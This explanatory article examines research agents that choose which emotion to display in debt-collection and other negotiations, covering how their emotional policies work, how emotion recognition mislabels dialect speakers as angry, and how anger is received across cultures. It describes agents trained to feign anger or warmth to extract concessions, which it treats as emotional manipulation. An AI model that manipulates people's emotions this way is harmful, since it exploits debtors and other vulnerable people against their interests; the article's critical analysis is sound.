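# Hazards of deploying AI agents that adapt their emotional expression

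## How an emotionally adaptive agent works

An emotionally adaptive agent is an AI agent that chooses which emotion to express based on the state of the interaction. Its counterpart may be a person (a debtor, a shopper, a caller with a complaint) or another AI agent. Most such agents are language models with an added emotional policy, a rule that maps the state of the interaction to the emotion the agent shows next. The agent doesn't need to feel anything to do this. *The Social Effects of Emotions* (Van Kleef and Côté, 2022), a review of the psychological research, defines an emotional expression as a public display that suggests an emotion, whether or not the emotion is present, and counts written text as one form.

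A chatbot whose developer gave it a fixed warm tone before release falls outside the definition, because its tone stays the same whatever the counterpart does. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It compares an adaptive agent that haggles over the price of goods with one that got no emotional instructions and one that held a single emotion throughout. The adaptive agent differs from both because training tunes its choice of emotion to raise a reward, a score based on results such as money saved or days until repayment. Such an agent uses warmth as a bargaining move, and training would favour irritation if that brought repayment sooner.

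### The loop

The creditor's agent in *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes through nearly the whole cycle, from reading an emotion to updating the policy. For example, a dialogue in *EmoDebt* (2025), a paper from the same group, involves a business that owes $15,700. It opens with the creditor's agent asking for full payment within 7 days. The debtor, also a language model, says it is surprised by the short timeline, mentions cash-flow trouble and offers to pay in 150 days.

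EQ-Negotiator would first label the emotion in that reply, in this case as surprise. To get the label, it sends a language model the debtor's message, the dialogue so far, some sample conversations and definitions of seven emotional states (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral), and the model returns one of the seven.

EQ-Negotiator then chooses an emotion to show, normally the one with the highest payoff for the creditor in a table covering every pairing of debtor and creditor emotions. The table follows a pattern called "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the agent stays cooperative after joy, surprise or a neutral message and turns cautious after anger, disgust or fear. When at least four of the debtor's last five messages carry negative emotions, a hidden Markov model takes over. It estimates from the sequence of visible emotions which of four underlying modes the negotiation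 is in (cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic) and picks the emotion with the best expected result. A single expression of surprise does not trigger the model, so the agent would stay cooperative.

Putting the emotion into words takes very little engineering. A program inserts the chosen emotion into the prompt, and the language model writes a message that expresses it. In EvoEmo the inserted line can be as short as "You feel [angry]." The creditor's prompt in *EmoDistill* (2026), another debt-collection system, has a slot for the emotion and tells the model to use the style given there. In the dialogue over the $15,700, the creditor's agent acknowledges that cash is tight and offers 20 days.

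The debtor answers with 140 days and more surprise, and the cycle starts again. A judge model, a language model used to score another model's dialogue, checks whether the two sides have reached agreement or the talks have broken down. After eighteen messages, the two sides settle on 120 days. One of EmoDebt's measures divides the agreed time by the creditor's target. The result here is about 17, which is poor for the creditor, whose agent gave up 113 days while the debtor gave up 30.

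The last step, the update, works from a separate number, the reward, which EmoDebt computes from the days until payment and the number of rounds, with a fixed penalty if the talks fail. Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, include a version that updates during the negotiation itself. One part of their system keeps a table of values Q(s, a), where the state s records both parties' current emotions, the phase of the talks and whether the gap between offers is large or small, and the action a is the emotion to show. After each turn the table changes by the rule

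Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [R + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where R is the reward just received and s′ the state that followed. Each entry thus moves a tenth of the way towards the reward plus a discounted estimate of the best that can come next. Seven emotions on each side, four phases, two gap sizes and seven possible actions make 2,744 entries. The debt negotiations in the EmoMAS tests mostly ran to between 15 and 20 rounds, so a single conversation can touch fewer than one entry in a hundred. Whatever such a table knows about a new debtor comes mostly from earlier ones.

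EmoDebt and EvoEmo instead store the policy in a transition matrix, a table whose entry P(i, j) is the probability that an agent showing emotion i now will show emotion j at the next turn. Each row adds up to 1. EmoDebt's matrix starts from values based on psychological research. For example, an angry creditor initially has a probability of 0.25 of staying angry, 0.15 of turning neutral and 0.10 of turning happy. EmoDebt then adjusts the matrix's 49 probabilities through repeated trial negotiations.

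The row depends only on the agent's own last emotion, so the odds are the same whether the debtor is furious or frightened. EmoDebt adapts to its counterparts through training over many negotiations, while EQ-Negotiator and EmoMAS also respond to the person or program they are negotiating with.

The agent's messages may convey little of the chosen emotion to the counterpart. In a second EmoDebt dialogue, the creditor was assigned surprise, but none of its messages express it. After the greeting, every message opens with "I understand", as in the first dialogue.

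### Why a displayed emotion moves a bargain

The case for emotion as a bargaining tool rests on experiments with people. Gerben van Kleef, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, organised much of this evidence into an account called emotions as social information. Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead argue in *An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making* (2010) that negotiators treat the other side's emotions as evidence of what it wants and how much it could give up, because they seldom know either and have reason to doubt what it tells them.

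Emotional expressions influence negotiations partly through what people infer from them. People assume that an angry negotiator is tough and ambitious, so they offer more, whereas they assume that a happy one is lenient and demand more. Disappointment suggests that a negotiator had hoped for a better deal, and it can also win concessions. People read guilt as an admission of having claimed too much, so they concede less, even though they like the guilty negotiator more.

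The rest of the effect comes from the feelings that an expression provokes in the other person. Anger provokes anger or fear, disappointment can cause guilt, and distress can draw sympathy. Van Kleef and his co-authors expect what people infer from an expression to matter more in competitive settings, and their emotional reactions to matter more in cooperative ones. Experiments that van Kleef and Côté review found both effects in negotiations by text message, so the findings are relevant to agents that have no face.

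That review found that negotiators with less power respond more strongly to a counterpart's anger than negotiators with more. A debtor usually has less power than a collector. The review also found that anger wins more when it follows happiness, because the target is then more likely to blame their own behaviour for the change. This effect of order is a reason to train a policy over sequences of emotions, as the transition matrix does, instead of looking for the one best emotion.

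Anger also has drawbacks that a settlement date does not measure. In one experiment, people who conceded to an angry negotiator felt mistreated and later retaliated in secret by assigning that negotiator unappealing tasks. In another, people were more likely to deceive angry bargainers.

Emotional expression must work differently between two language models. Long and colleagues argue in the EvoEmo paper that emotional words accompany particular stances in the human writing on which models train, so an emotional cue from one model steers the text that the other produces. This is plausible, but it means that a policy's success against a model is weak evidence of how it would affect a person. EQ-Negotiator, EmoDebt, EvoEmo, EmoMAS and the DebtGPT system described below all faced only other language models in their tests, and those models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, have since been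 superseded.

In the second printed EmoDebt dialogue, the creditor offers 60 days, which a human debtor would probably have accepted. The debtor agent instead thanks the creditor for offering 30 and asks for 45. The creditor agrees, and the deal is counted as a successful recovery.

Real debtors are also less polite than simulated ones. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had access to 1,000 conversations between human collectors and debtors. One debtor, warned about damage to their credit record, replied, "I don't care. Don't use that to threaten me." Another invited the collector to sue.

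Even against models, the benefit is uneven. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, EmoMAS reached agreement in all of its debt negotiations, compared with 90% for an agent without emotional guidance, but its average score for the terms was only 14.8 versus 14.5, with almost identical confidence intervals. In negotiations over surgery dates, the unguided agent reached agreement slightly more often (86% versus 84%). Three of the Cambridge group's four systems also take their debt cases from the same set of 100 invented scenarios, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

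### Where such agents work and where they are proposed

Companies already sell agents for several of the settings where a well-chosen emotion might be useful. *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI has begun to arrange payments under lenders' rules and help borrowers choose a hardship programme, while staff review cases in which the terms are still too high. In *With AI scrutiny growing in debt collection, DROS.ai launches voice agents* (2026), the vendor DROS.ai announced software that makes collection calls.

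Other agents act for the customer. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They were limited to subscribers paying $100 a month until December 2026, when OpenAI extended them to Europe and to subscribers paying $20, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Grok Bot calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Many of those businesses have AI agents answering the phone, so the negotiation between two agents that the prototypes simulate also occurs in commercial use.

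These accounts document agents that bargain, collect and buy, but none describes a policy for choosing emotions. Adding one would take little work, since the prototypes need only a labelling prompt, a table and one inserted line.

The systems known to choose emotions strategically are research prototypes. Some have close ties to industry. Yang and colleagues work at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and their debt-collection agent, DebtGPT, learned from simulated debtors modelled on real conversations. "Emotional appeasement" is one of the nine collector strategies they defined. EvoEmo covers sales from the buyer's side. *Are emojis better?* applies van Kleef's account to the emojis that generative AI uses in customer service replies.

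Long and colleagues propose the widest range of uses for EmoMAS. Besides debt, they built test scenarios in which an agent negotiates surgery dates with patients, waiting times with injured disaster survivors, and bedtime with students. They also envisage companion robots that calm anxious children at night. Companion chatbots for adults are already on the market, and their developers may want to optimise only for longer conversations.

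### The hazards EmoDebt names

Long and colleagues list "risks of emotional manipulation, and varying cross-cultural emotional norms" among the problems that anyone deploying EmoDebt would have to address. They add that its static policies may not keep up with debtors whose behaviour changes. Each of these hazards comes from a particular part of the loop.

The cultural hazard begins with the labels and payoffs. Every culture has display rules, which are norms about which emotions people may show, to whom and how strongly. EQ-Negotiator starts with the same seven emotion labels and the same payoff table for every debtor, and EmoDebt's starting matrix does not account for where the debtor lives. Showing disappointment may win a concession in one country and cause offence in another. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on anger and other emotional displays.

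Emotional manipulation is influence that works through a person's emotions by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often against their interests. The EmoDebt paper mainly addresses the threat of a debtor's agent faking anger or distress to win concessions from a sympathetic creditor's agent. But a policy that learns to counter such tactics can also learn to use them against debtors. EmoDebt's reward is based on days and rounds, and doesn't account for any harm a settlement does to the debtor.

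The danger is greatest for vulnerable people, whose age, health, distress, isolation or dependence makes emotional influence more likely to work or more harmful. Debt collectors deal with many such people. PYMNTS reports that 45% of subprime consumers fell behind on bills after a financial shock. Long and colleagues concede that the matrices EmoDebt learns are hard to explain in simple psychological terms, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell a considerate policy from an exploitative one.

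The third hazard comes from either updating the agent or failing to update it. EmoDebt learns in simulation and is deployed as a static policy, which means it is no longer updated once in use. But debtors keep changing. They learn the agent's habits, their finances worsen, or they hand the conversation to an agent of their own. This creates distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters in use. Long and colleagues propose continual learning, which updates the agent from its interactions after release while keeping what it learned before. The trial negotiations would then take place with real debtors.

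## Reading the other party's emotion, and misreading it

An emotionally adaptive agent responds to a label for the other party's emotion, which can be wrong. In EQ-Negotiator, the recognition step reduces each of the debtor's messages to a one-word label, such as "Anger". The steps that choose the agent's own emotion use nothing from the debtor's messages except the current label and the earlier ones.

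### From words, voices and faces to a label

The simplest way to label the emotion in a text is to look up its words in a list that links each one to emotions. Trained classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, gives every emotion a score, and the user sets how high that score must be for the emotion to count as present. EQ-Negotiator uses a general-purpose language model to identify the emotion.

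Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, compared seven such systems on 875 tweets that people had labelled for seven emotions. The best was GPT-4o-mini, one of the models EQ-Negotiator ran on. Averaged over the emotions, it detected 70% of those the annotators had labelled, but only 55% of the emotions it reported matched their labels. The word list scored 18% and 20%. Newer models may well do better, but part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the annotators. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no system could have matched them all.

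An agent on the telephone can transcribe speech and label the emotion in the text. This discards the tone of voice and adds transcription errors to labelling errors. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research in which Zoom's automatic captions did significantly worse on African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent can instead measure pitch, loudness and pace and compare them with recordings that listeners have labelled. But people speak loudly or fast for many reasons besides emotion, including a bad line.

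Software reads emotion from a face in two steps. It first detects movements of the facial muscles, often using the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement. Unit 4 is a lowered brow, and unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, report that programs agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. In a 2017 contest that used less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Better software can close that gap. The second step is to infer an emotion from the movements, such as anger from a lowered brow. That inference depends on whether angry people lower their brows and other people don't, which better software can't change.

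### What seven labels leave out

Apart from neutral, EQ-Negotiator's labels match the emotions for which the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed universal facial expressions. The list lacks some distinctions a debt collector would need. For instance, it puts confusion under surprise, so a debtor who doesn't understand the terms gets the same label as one who is amazed by them. The system's payoff table then assigns the highest payoff to answering surprise with surprise.

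Shame has no label, although many people feel it about debt. A camera might not help, since *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* cites shame as an emotion that shows in the body but not in the face. Disappointment is labelled as sadness, even though van Kleef and colleagues found that it has its own effect on bargaining.

People can tell many more states apart than this. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) let participants describe faces with 48 terms and found 28 distinct kinds of meaning. These kinds blended into one another, and viewers recognised the blends about as consistently as the clear cases. EQ-Negotiator's prompt limits the answer to the strongest emotion, so a debtor who is frightened and a little annoyed is labelled as only one of these, and mild irritation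 gets the same label as fury.

A short list also makes labels look more reliable than they are. Barrett and colleagues note that making people choose among six emotion words for a scowling face inflates their agreement, because they cannot answer that the person is confused or in pain. When researchers told participants stories about other states, many described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". The language model in EQ-Negotiator must also choose from a fixed list, which has no option for an unclear emotion. Long and colleagues kept the seven labels in EmoMAS, although pain would be a useful label for the injured survivors in its tests.

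### How EQ-Negotiator turns resistance into anger

The recognition prompt defines anger to include frustration, hostility, defensiveness, firm refusals and "but" statements. It then lists clues specific to debt collection. "I'm struggling" counts as anger, and explicitly not as fear, if the debtor also resists. "That's the best I can do" counts as anger, and so does explaining a hardship while pushing back. The prompt reserves sadness and fear for debtors who show genuine distress and do not push back. Long and colleagues describe the earlier dialogue as part of the input, but their printed template has a slot only for the debtor's message.

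The designers intended the rule to help the agent withstand debtors who fake distress, since a collector who gives way to every story of hardship will recover little. But the rule treats a bargaining position as a feeling. A debtor who cannot pay in 20 days has to say so, and almost any way of saying so counts as resistance. If the business that owed $15,700 had not also said that it was surprised, the clues would have indicated anger.

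The error then carries through to the reply. Suppose a debtor writes, "I've lost my biggest customer. I'm sorry, but I can't pay before spring." Most readers would call this sad, whereas the clues make it anger. These are the creditor's payoffs for each emotion its agent could show:

| Debtor's label | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
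| Sadness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fear | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the debtor is labelled sad, the best replies are sadness and neutral, at 3 each. If the label is anger, the best are surprise and neutral, at 2 each, and the value of showing sadness drops to 1. The agent's instructions for sadness call for "an empathetic and understanding tone", while those for surprise include "showing amazement at the situation". Long and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. A program that chose whichever tied emotion they list first would answer a sad debtor with sympathy, but with amazement if it misread the debtor as angry. Their own ethics check counts such amazement as manipulative language. Mistaking fear for anger does less damage, because the best reply to fear is neutral, which is still tied for best when the label is anger.

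These payoffs are starting values that Long and colleagues took from psychological theory, and the system adjusts them as it negotiates. The creditor's prompt also requires every offer to move towards the debtor's position, so one wrong label is likely to change the agent's tone more than the terms it offers. Long and colleagues do not report how often the labels are right.

### When four messages out of five are negative

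A run of negative labels has larger consequences, because the system switches to the hidden Markov model and its four modes when four or more of five messages are labelled negative. The confrontational mode is meant for debtors who manipulate, threaten or keep avoiding the issue, and its sample phrases include "This is non-negotiable". The distressed mode is meant for debtors in real difficulty and has a calming tone.

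After each turn, the probability that the model gives to a mode is proportional to

(how likely the mode makes the latest pair of emotions) × (how likely the mode was before that pair appeared).

Each false anger label enters this calculation. Labeling a neutral statement as negative brings the switch closer, and "That's the best I can do" can be neutral. Mistaking sadness or fear for anger doesn't, because all three count as negative.

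If each message has the same probability p of getting a negative label, independently of the others, the chance that a window of five messages triggers the switch is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The probability of a switch is about 3% at p = 0.3 and about 34% at p = 0.6, so doubling the rate of negative labels makes a switch about eleven times as likely. The agent could treat two debtors with the same finances and the same offer this differently just because one writes drily and the other complains freely.

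In real conversations, a debtor's mood carries over from one message to the next, which narrows the ratio. In the extreme case, where all five messages share a label, the switch would fire in 30% and 60% of windows. How often it fires also depends on the length of the conversation. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides and no emotional instructions for the debtor, EQ-Negotiator's negotiations lasted 3.7 rounds on average, hardly long enough for four negative messages. They averaged 8.5 rounds when the debtor had instructions to stay angry.

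### Dialect and false anger

The Los Angeles tweets in the Dorn study show that gaps this large can arise between groups of speakers. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from 2010 to 2014 for features of AAVE such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". About half of the 875 labelled tweets were dense in these features. Only African American annotators fluent in AAVE labelled that half, because outsiders often misjudge the dialect's tone. For example, "You're a fool" can be friendly banter.

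The emotion classifier SpanEmo wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets in General American English that contained none, and in 60% of such tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini made this error less often overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE as on General American English, and it missed joy four times as often on AAVE. Profanity seems to explain part of the gap. It was more strongly associated with the labels given by the models and by outsiders than with those given by people who speak the dialect.

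The study had only three AAVE-speaking annotators, and one or two of them judged each AAVE tweet. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low threshold that probably increased false alarms in both dialects. Lenient annotators are unlikely to explain the false alarms, since the AAVE speakers generally reported more anger than the outsiders did. The study used tweets rather than debt negotiations, but a debt collector's prompt that treats every "but" as a sign of anger seems more likely to add false alarms than to remove them.

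EQ-Negotiator does not use SpanEmo, but SpanEmo's error rates suggest how a dialect gap could affect the switch. Suppose that one in five messages is truly negative for each of two debtors, one who speaks General American English and one who speaks AAVE. If the labeller caught all of those messages and found false anger in the rest at SpanEmo's rate for each dialect, it would mark 40% of the General American English speaker's messages as negative and 68% of the AAVE speaker's. If the errors were independent, the switch would fire in about 9% of windows for the first debtor and 49% for the second.

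### The dispute over universal expressions

If everyone expressed anger in the same way, better training data could eventually remove such errors. Ekman and his colleagues made the classic case for universality by showing photographs of six expressions to people in different cultures, most of whom matched them to the same emotions. Recent studies use much more data. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to identify which expressions occur in which situations, such as weddings and sporting competitions. The associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions.

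The software in that work had learned from ratings made in a single culture. Brooks and colleagues, several of whom work at the emotion-AI company Hume AI, avoided this weakness by asking 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate faces from 4,659 images in front of a webcam and rate what each one expressed. A neural network then learned to predict each country's ratings separately, without any information about which words were translations of each other. Of the 28 kinds of meaning it found, 21, including anger, fear, sadness and joy, were much the same in all six countries.

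This is strong evidence that people in different countries read many faces alike, but it leaves room for error. The meanings were 63% preserved overall, and the rest reflects some mix of cultural difference, imperfect translation and sampling error. One expression that meant awkwardness in three countries meant determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review of research on artificial faces, adds that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western ones.

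Brooks and colleagues measured what a face conveys to those who see it and deliberately left aside what the person feels. But an agent that has to judge whether a debtor is in distress needs to know what the debtor feels, and the evidence that faces show this is much weaker. Barrett and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people in an emotional episode made the predicted face about 22% of the time, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In the later, published version of the meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average at 0.13 for studies that measured the full expression.

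*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, a 2023 reply to that meta-analysis, argues from the same data that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect size in social psychology. Both papers can be right, because an association can be strong by research standards and still too weak for judging one person. Suppose that 10% of callers are angry, and that 30% of the angry callers scowl but only 10% of the others do. Angry callers are then three times as likely to scowl. But out of 1,000 callers, 30 would scowl in anger and 90 for some other reason, so an agent that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong three times out of four.

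Researchers seldom report the second rate, how often people scowl without being angry. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use such technology to decide what people feel. Their argument concerns faces, so it applies most directly to agents with cameras, such as the companion and rescue robots that the EmoMAS team has in mind, but the same arithmetic applies when an agent interprets an angry-sounding sentence.

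Context helps people read emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, viewers read actors' faces differently when they also knew the scenario the actor was responding to. EQ-Negotiator's clues are meant to provide this kind of context, but they provide the same context for every debtor, and it reflects the creditor's view of what resistance means.

### Doubt, questions and local tests

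One remedy is to have the recogniser report its uncertainty. Suppose it returned a 50% chance of sadness and a 50% chance of anger for the debtor who lost a customer. The agent could then average the two rows of the payoff table. Neutral would score 2.5, and sadness and surprise 2 each, so the agent would show the debtor neither surprise nor sympathy. Neutral beats sadness whenever there is any chance of anger, because the two score the same if the debtor is sad and neutral scores higher if the debtor is angry. Reporting uncertainty therefore makes this agent blander, and making it kinder would require changing the payoffs.

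Using the recogniser's uncertainty would improve the threshold more. If the recogniser gave each of five messages a 60% chance of being negative, a system that counts only the more likely label would record five negative messages and switch. Adding the probabilities instead gives three, which is below the threshold. This works only if the probabilities are accurate for the person in question, and a model that misreads a dialect may assign high probabilities to its mistakes.

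The agent can also ask debtors how they feel. Researchers usually rely on such reports, but Barrett and colleagues caution that people are sometimes unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Debtors also have a reason to exaggerate. Asking about circumstances ("Would a smaller first payment help?") avoids some of these problems, because the answer is useful whatever the debtor feels. It also lets debtors correct a wrong impression, which they can't do if the agent labels their emotion without telling them.

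Better prompts and more varied training data seem to help less. Dorn and colleagues found that adding worked examples or step-by-step explanations to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on oral histories and community publications, still falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAVE, compared with 2.8 times for the original model.

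That leaves testing the recogniser on messages from the people it will serve, with labels from members of the same community. Such a test can miss a bias if it measures only average precision, the share of reported emotions that the annotators confirm. GPT-4o-mini's average precision was slightly higher on the AAVE tweets (57%) than on the whole sample (55%), and its excess of false anger appeared only when the researchers separated the results by emotion and type of error. For an agent like EQ-Negotiator, a local test would also need to record how often each group of debtors triggers the switch.

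## How the same emotional display is received in different cultures

An agent that labelled every emotion correctly would still have to choose which emotion to show. The best choice depends partly on display rules, the norms for showing emotion in the debtor's culture. In an experiment published in 1972, Japanese and American participants watched stressful films. Both groups showed disgust and other negative emotions when alone, but the Japanese participants covered these expressions with smiles when an experimenter was in the room, while the Americans did not.

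Research has found that Western cultures generally accept strong displays of emotion, while East Asian cultures more often expect people to tone them down. Anger is a likely point of conflict because it puts one person's wishes ahead of harmony with others. In a negotiation, anger can win a concession by making the negotiator seem tough, or lose one by causing resentment. A culture's norms for showing emotion affect which reaction is stronger. Someone who expects anger in a negotiation can treat it as information about the other side's limits, while someone who finds it inappropriate is more likely to take offence.

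### Where anger wins concessions and where it loses them

Most experiments in which anger won concessions had Western participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes*. Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux looked for a cultural difference in three experiments, published in 2010, that compared European American students with a group of Asian and Asian American students at a university in the western United States.

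In the first experiment, 130 participants read a scenario in which they were selling technical equipment to a client who wanted a warranty they did not want to give. The client's words were the same for everyone, but in one version the last four statements came "in an angry tone" and ended in exclamation marks. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to include the warranty. The client's anger raised the European Americans' ratings and lowered those of the Asian and Asian American participants.

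In the second experiment, 155 students sold mobile phones over a computer and earned points that improved their chances in a cash lottery. They believed the buyer was another student, but it was a program making a fixed series of offers. In one version, its messages included lines such as "This offer makes me really angry." The same reversal appeared, this time in the students' actual offers.

In both experiments, anger raised concessions by a little over half a standard deviation among the European Americans and lowered them by a similar amount among the others. This effect accounted for 7% or 8% of the variance in concessions within each group. Both groups rated the angry party as equally angry, so their different reactions did not come from a difference in recognising the emotion.

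The third experiment tested whether norms caused the difference. All 182 participants faced the angry buyer. The researchers told some that most people express anger in negotiations and that it was acceptable in this study, told others the opposite, and gave the rest no guidance. Without guidance, European Americans conceded more than Asian and Asian American participants, and cultural background explained 15% of the variance. With either instruction, the gap disappeared. Asian and Asian American participants told that anger was acceptable conceded about as much as European Americans normally did, and European Americans told that it was unacceptable conceded as little as Asian and Asian American participants normally did.

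A brief statement about what was customary therefore removed a difference that might have looked like a fixed trait. Debt collection has its own customs, and a debtor who accepts anger from a rival trader may find it improper from a bank. The sample was also limited to students in the United States. The Asian and Asian American group of 245 included 86 from China, 54 from the United States and others from about nine more places.

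Kopelman and Rosette (2007), in *Cultural Variation in Response to Strategic Display of Emotions During Negotiations*, studied emotions that negotiators display deliberately to get a result. Participants imagined they were about to get married. A catering company that had estimated $14,000 for the reception now wanted $16,995, and its manager warned that another couple was interested in the date. An American actress played the manager on video, smiling and nodding in one version and antagonistic and insistent in the other. Participants could only accept or refuse.

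| Participants | Accepted the friendly manager's offer | Accepted the hostile manager's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Asian MBA students in a US-based programme | about 35% | 0% |
| 42 managers in Hong Kong | 71% | 14% |
| 34 managers in Israel | 57% | 50% |

Hostility made a large difference in Hong Kong but no reliable difference in Israel. Kopelman and Rosette link the Israeli result to *dugri*, a custom of straight talk in which bluntness shows sincerity. They also measured values and found that the Hong Kong managers placed more weight on conformity and tradition than the Israelis did.

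The groups were small. The percentages and test statistics fit only two acceptances among 14 Hong Kong managers who saw the hostile video, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. The journal version, *Cultural variation in response to strategic emotions in negotiations*, reports the same pattern. Together with the 2010 experiments, this is reasonable evidence that hostility can backfire among East Asian negotiators, but developers could not use it to calculate the payoff of each emotional display. The Israeli result does not support using anger in Israel either, because the hostile manager did no better there than the friendly one.

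### Who seems to be angry

People's responses also depend on who is showing the emotion. *Not all anger is created equal* (Adam and Shirako, 2013) starts from the stereotype that East Asians are emotionally inexpressive and European Americans are expressive. People who believe this should find anger from an East Asian negotiator more significant, because they expect it less.

Rice Business' *Depending On Your Background, It Can Help To Get Angry* describes the experiments. A preliminary survey of 70 people raised in the United States confirmed that the stereotype existed. In the first negotiation, participants played a project manager hiring an IT company and received an angry note from a simulated counterpart whose ethnicity they could see. They cooperated more with East Asian counterparts than with European American or Hispanic ones. In the second negotiation, 120 participants read a scenario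 and heard the counterpart by phone. Anger again worked better for East Asians, while calm negotiators from the two backgrounds tested did equally well.

The third experiment put 288 students into pairs to negotiate over a class project. Both East Asian and European American partners saw angry East Asians as tougher and more threatening than angry European Americans. In the last experiment, with 110 participants, the advantage appeared only among those who held the stereotype.

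These results are consistent with the 2010 experiments, in which participants did not know the angry buyer's background. They add that background as a second cultural variable. An agent has no ethnicity, but its developer gives it a name and perhaps a voice with an accent, which can suggest a background to users. The same angry message could therefore have different effects under different names, and a company that tested its policy with one voice would not know how it worked with another. People may also hold stereotypes about machines. Someone who expects software to be calm might find its anger especially striking, or might dismiss it as fake.

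### Anger that nobody feels

Anger that people dismiss as an act can do more harm than showing no anger. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef compared surface acting, in which people show anger without feeling it, with deep acting, in which they make themselves feel angry first.

Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real* describes an experiment in which researchers showed 140 undergraduates a 90-second video of a student offering $2,400 for a used car advertised at $3,500. In one version the actor showed no emotion, in another he faked anger by glaring and clenching his jaw, and in a third he recalled something that had made him angry. Participants acting as the seller asked for more after the faked anger than after no emotion, and for less after the real anger. Faked anger reduced their trust in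 the buyer, while real anger made him seem tougher. Faked anger also raised demands in a face-to-face experiment.

*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* found across four studies that feigned anger brought little benefit during the bargaining and a lasting disadvantage ("blowback") afterwards. A debt collector has more to lose from blowback than someone selling a car once, because a repayment plan depends on the debtor's cooperation for months.

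Some people do not mind faked anger. Hideg and van Kleef (2017), in *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions*, measured dialectical thinking, a tendency to accept contradictions as normal. They had 311 students sell a used car to a simulated buyer who appeared on video. Students who scored one standard deviation below the average asked for $143 more after faked anger than after real anger, and $128 more than after no emotion. Those who scored one standard deviation above it made similar demands in all three cases. The difference between high and low scorers was modest, explaining another 2% of the variation in demands, and was statistically uncertain once the researchers accounted for participants' earlier offers.

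Faked warmth had similar effects. In a field experiment with 74 people who had stopped to listen to a charity fundraiser, low scorers gave $1.40 less when the fundraiser was pretending to be happy. An agent that avoids anger and relies on cheerfulness could therefore still have this problem.

It's unclear how far these findings extend to software. People detect faking partly from awkward timing and uneven facial movements, which a text message doesn't have. The angry buyer in the phone-selling experiment was a program that felt no anger, and it still won concessions from European Americans, but they thought it was a person. A debtor who knows that the collector is software can conclude without any facial cue that it isn't angry, and may trust it less. The message could still work as a threat if the debtor takes it as a sign of what the bank plans to do. No participant in these experiments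 was told that the angry party was a machine, so the results don't show which reaction is more common.

### Whose norms language models carry

The emotional policy selects a label such as "angry", but the language model determines how an angry collector sounds. Long and colleagues ran all their EmoMAS experiments in English and acknowledge that they have not validated the system across cultures. They justify its emotion labels partly by saying that researchers have widely validated them across cultures. Even if people across cultures recognise the same emotions, that isn't enough, because the two groups in the phone-selling experiment agreed that the buyer was angry but reacted in opposite ways.

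Early tests suggested that models apply Western norms everywhere. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, found that embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, were centred on English-speaking culture. They also found that ChatGPT reflected Western emotional norms even when it answered in languages other than English. Belay and colleagues built *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark that compares models' predictions of which emotions an event would cause with labels from people in several cultures. They wrote new events and collected new labels instead of translating an English test. Performance varied with the language of the prompt.

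*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea of a simple Western bias. It starts from a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would more strongly express "engaging" emotions such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people to others. European Americans said they would more strongly express "disengaging" emotions such as pride and anger, which assert the individual.

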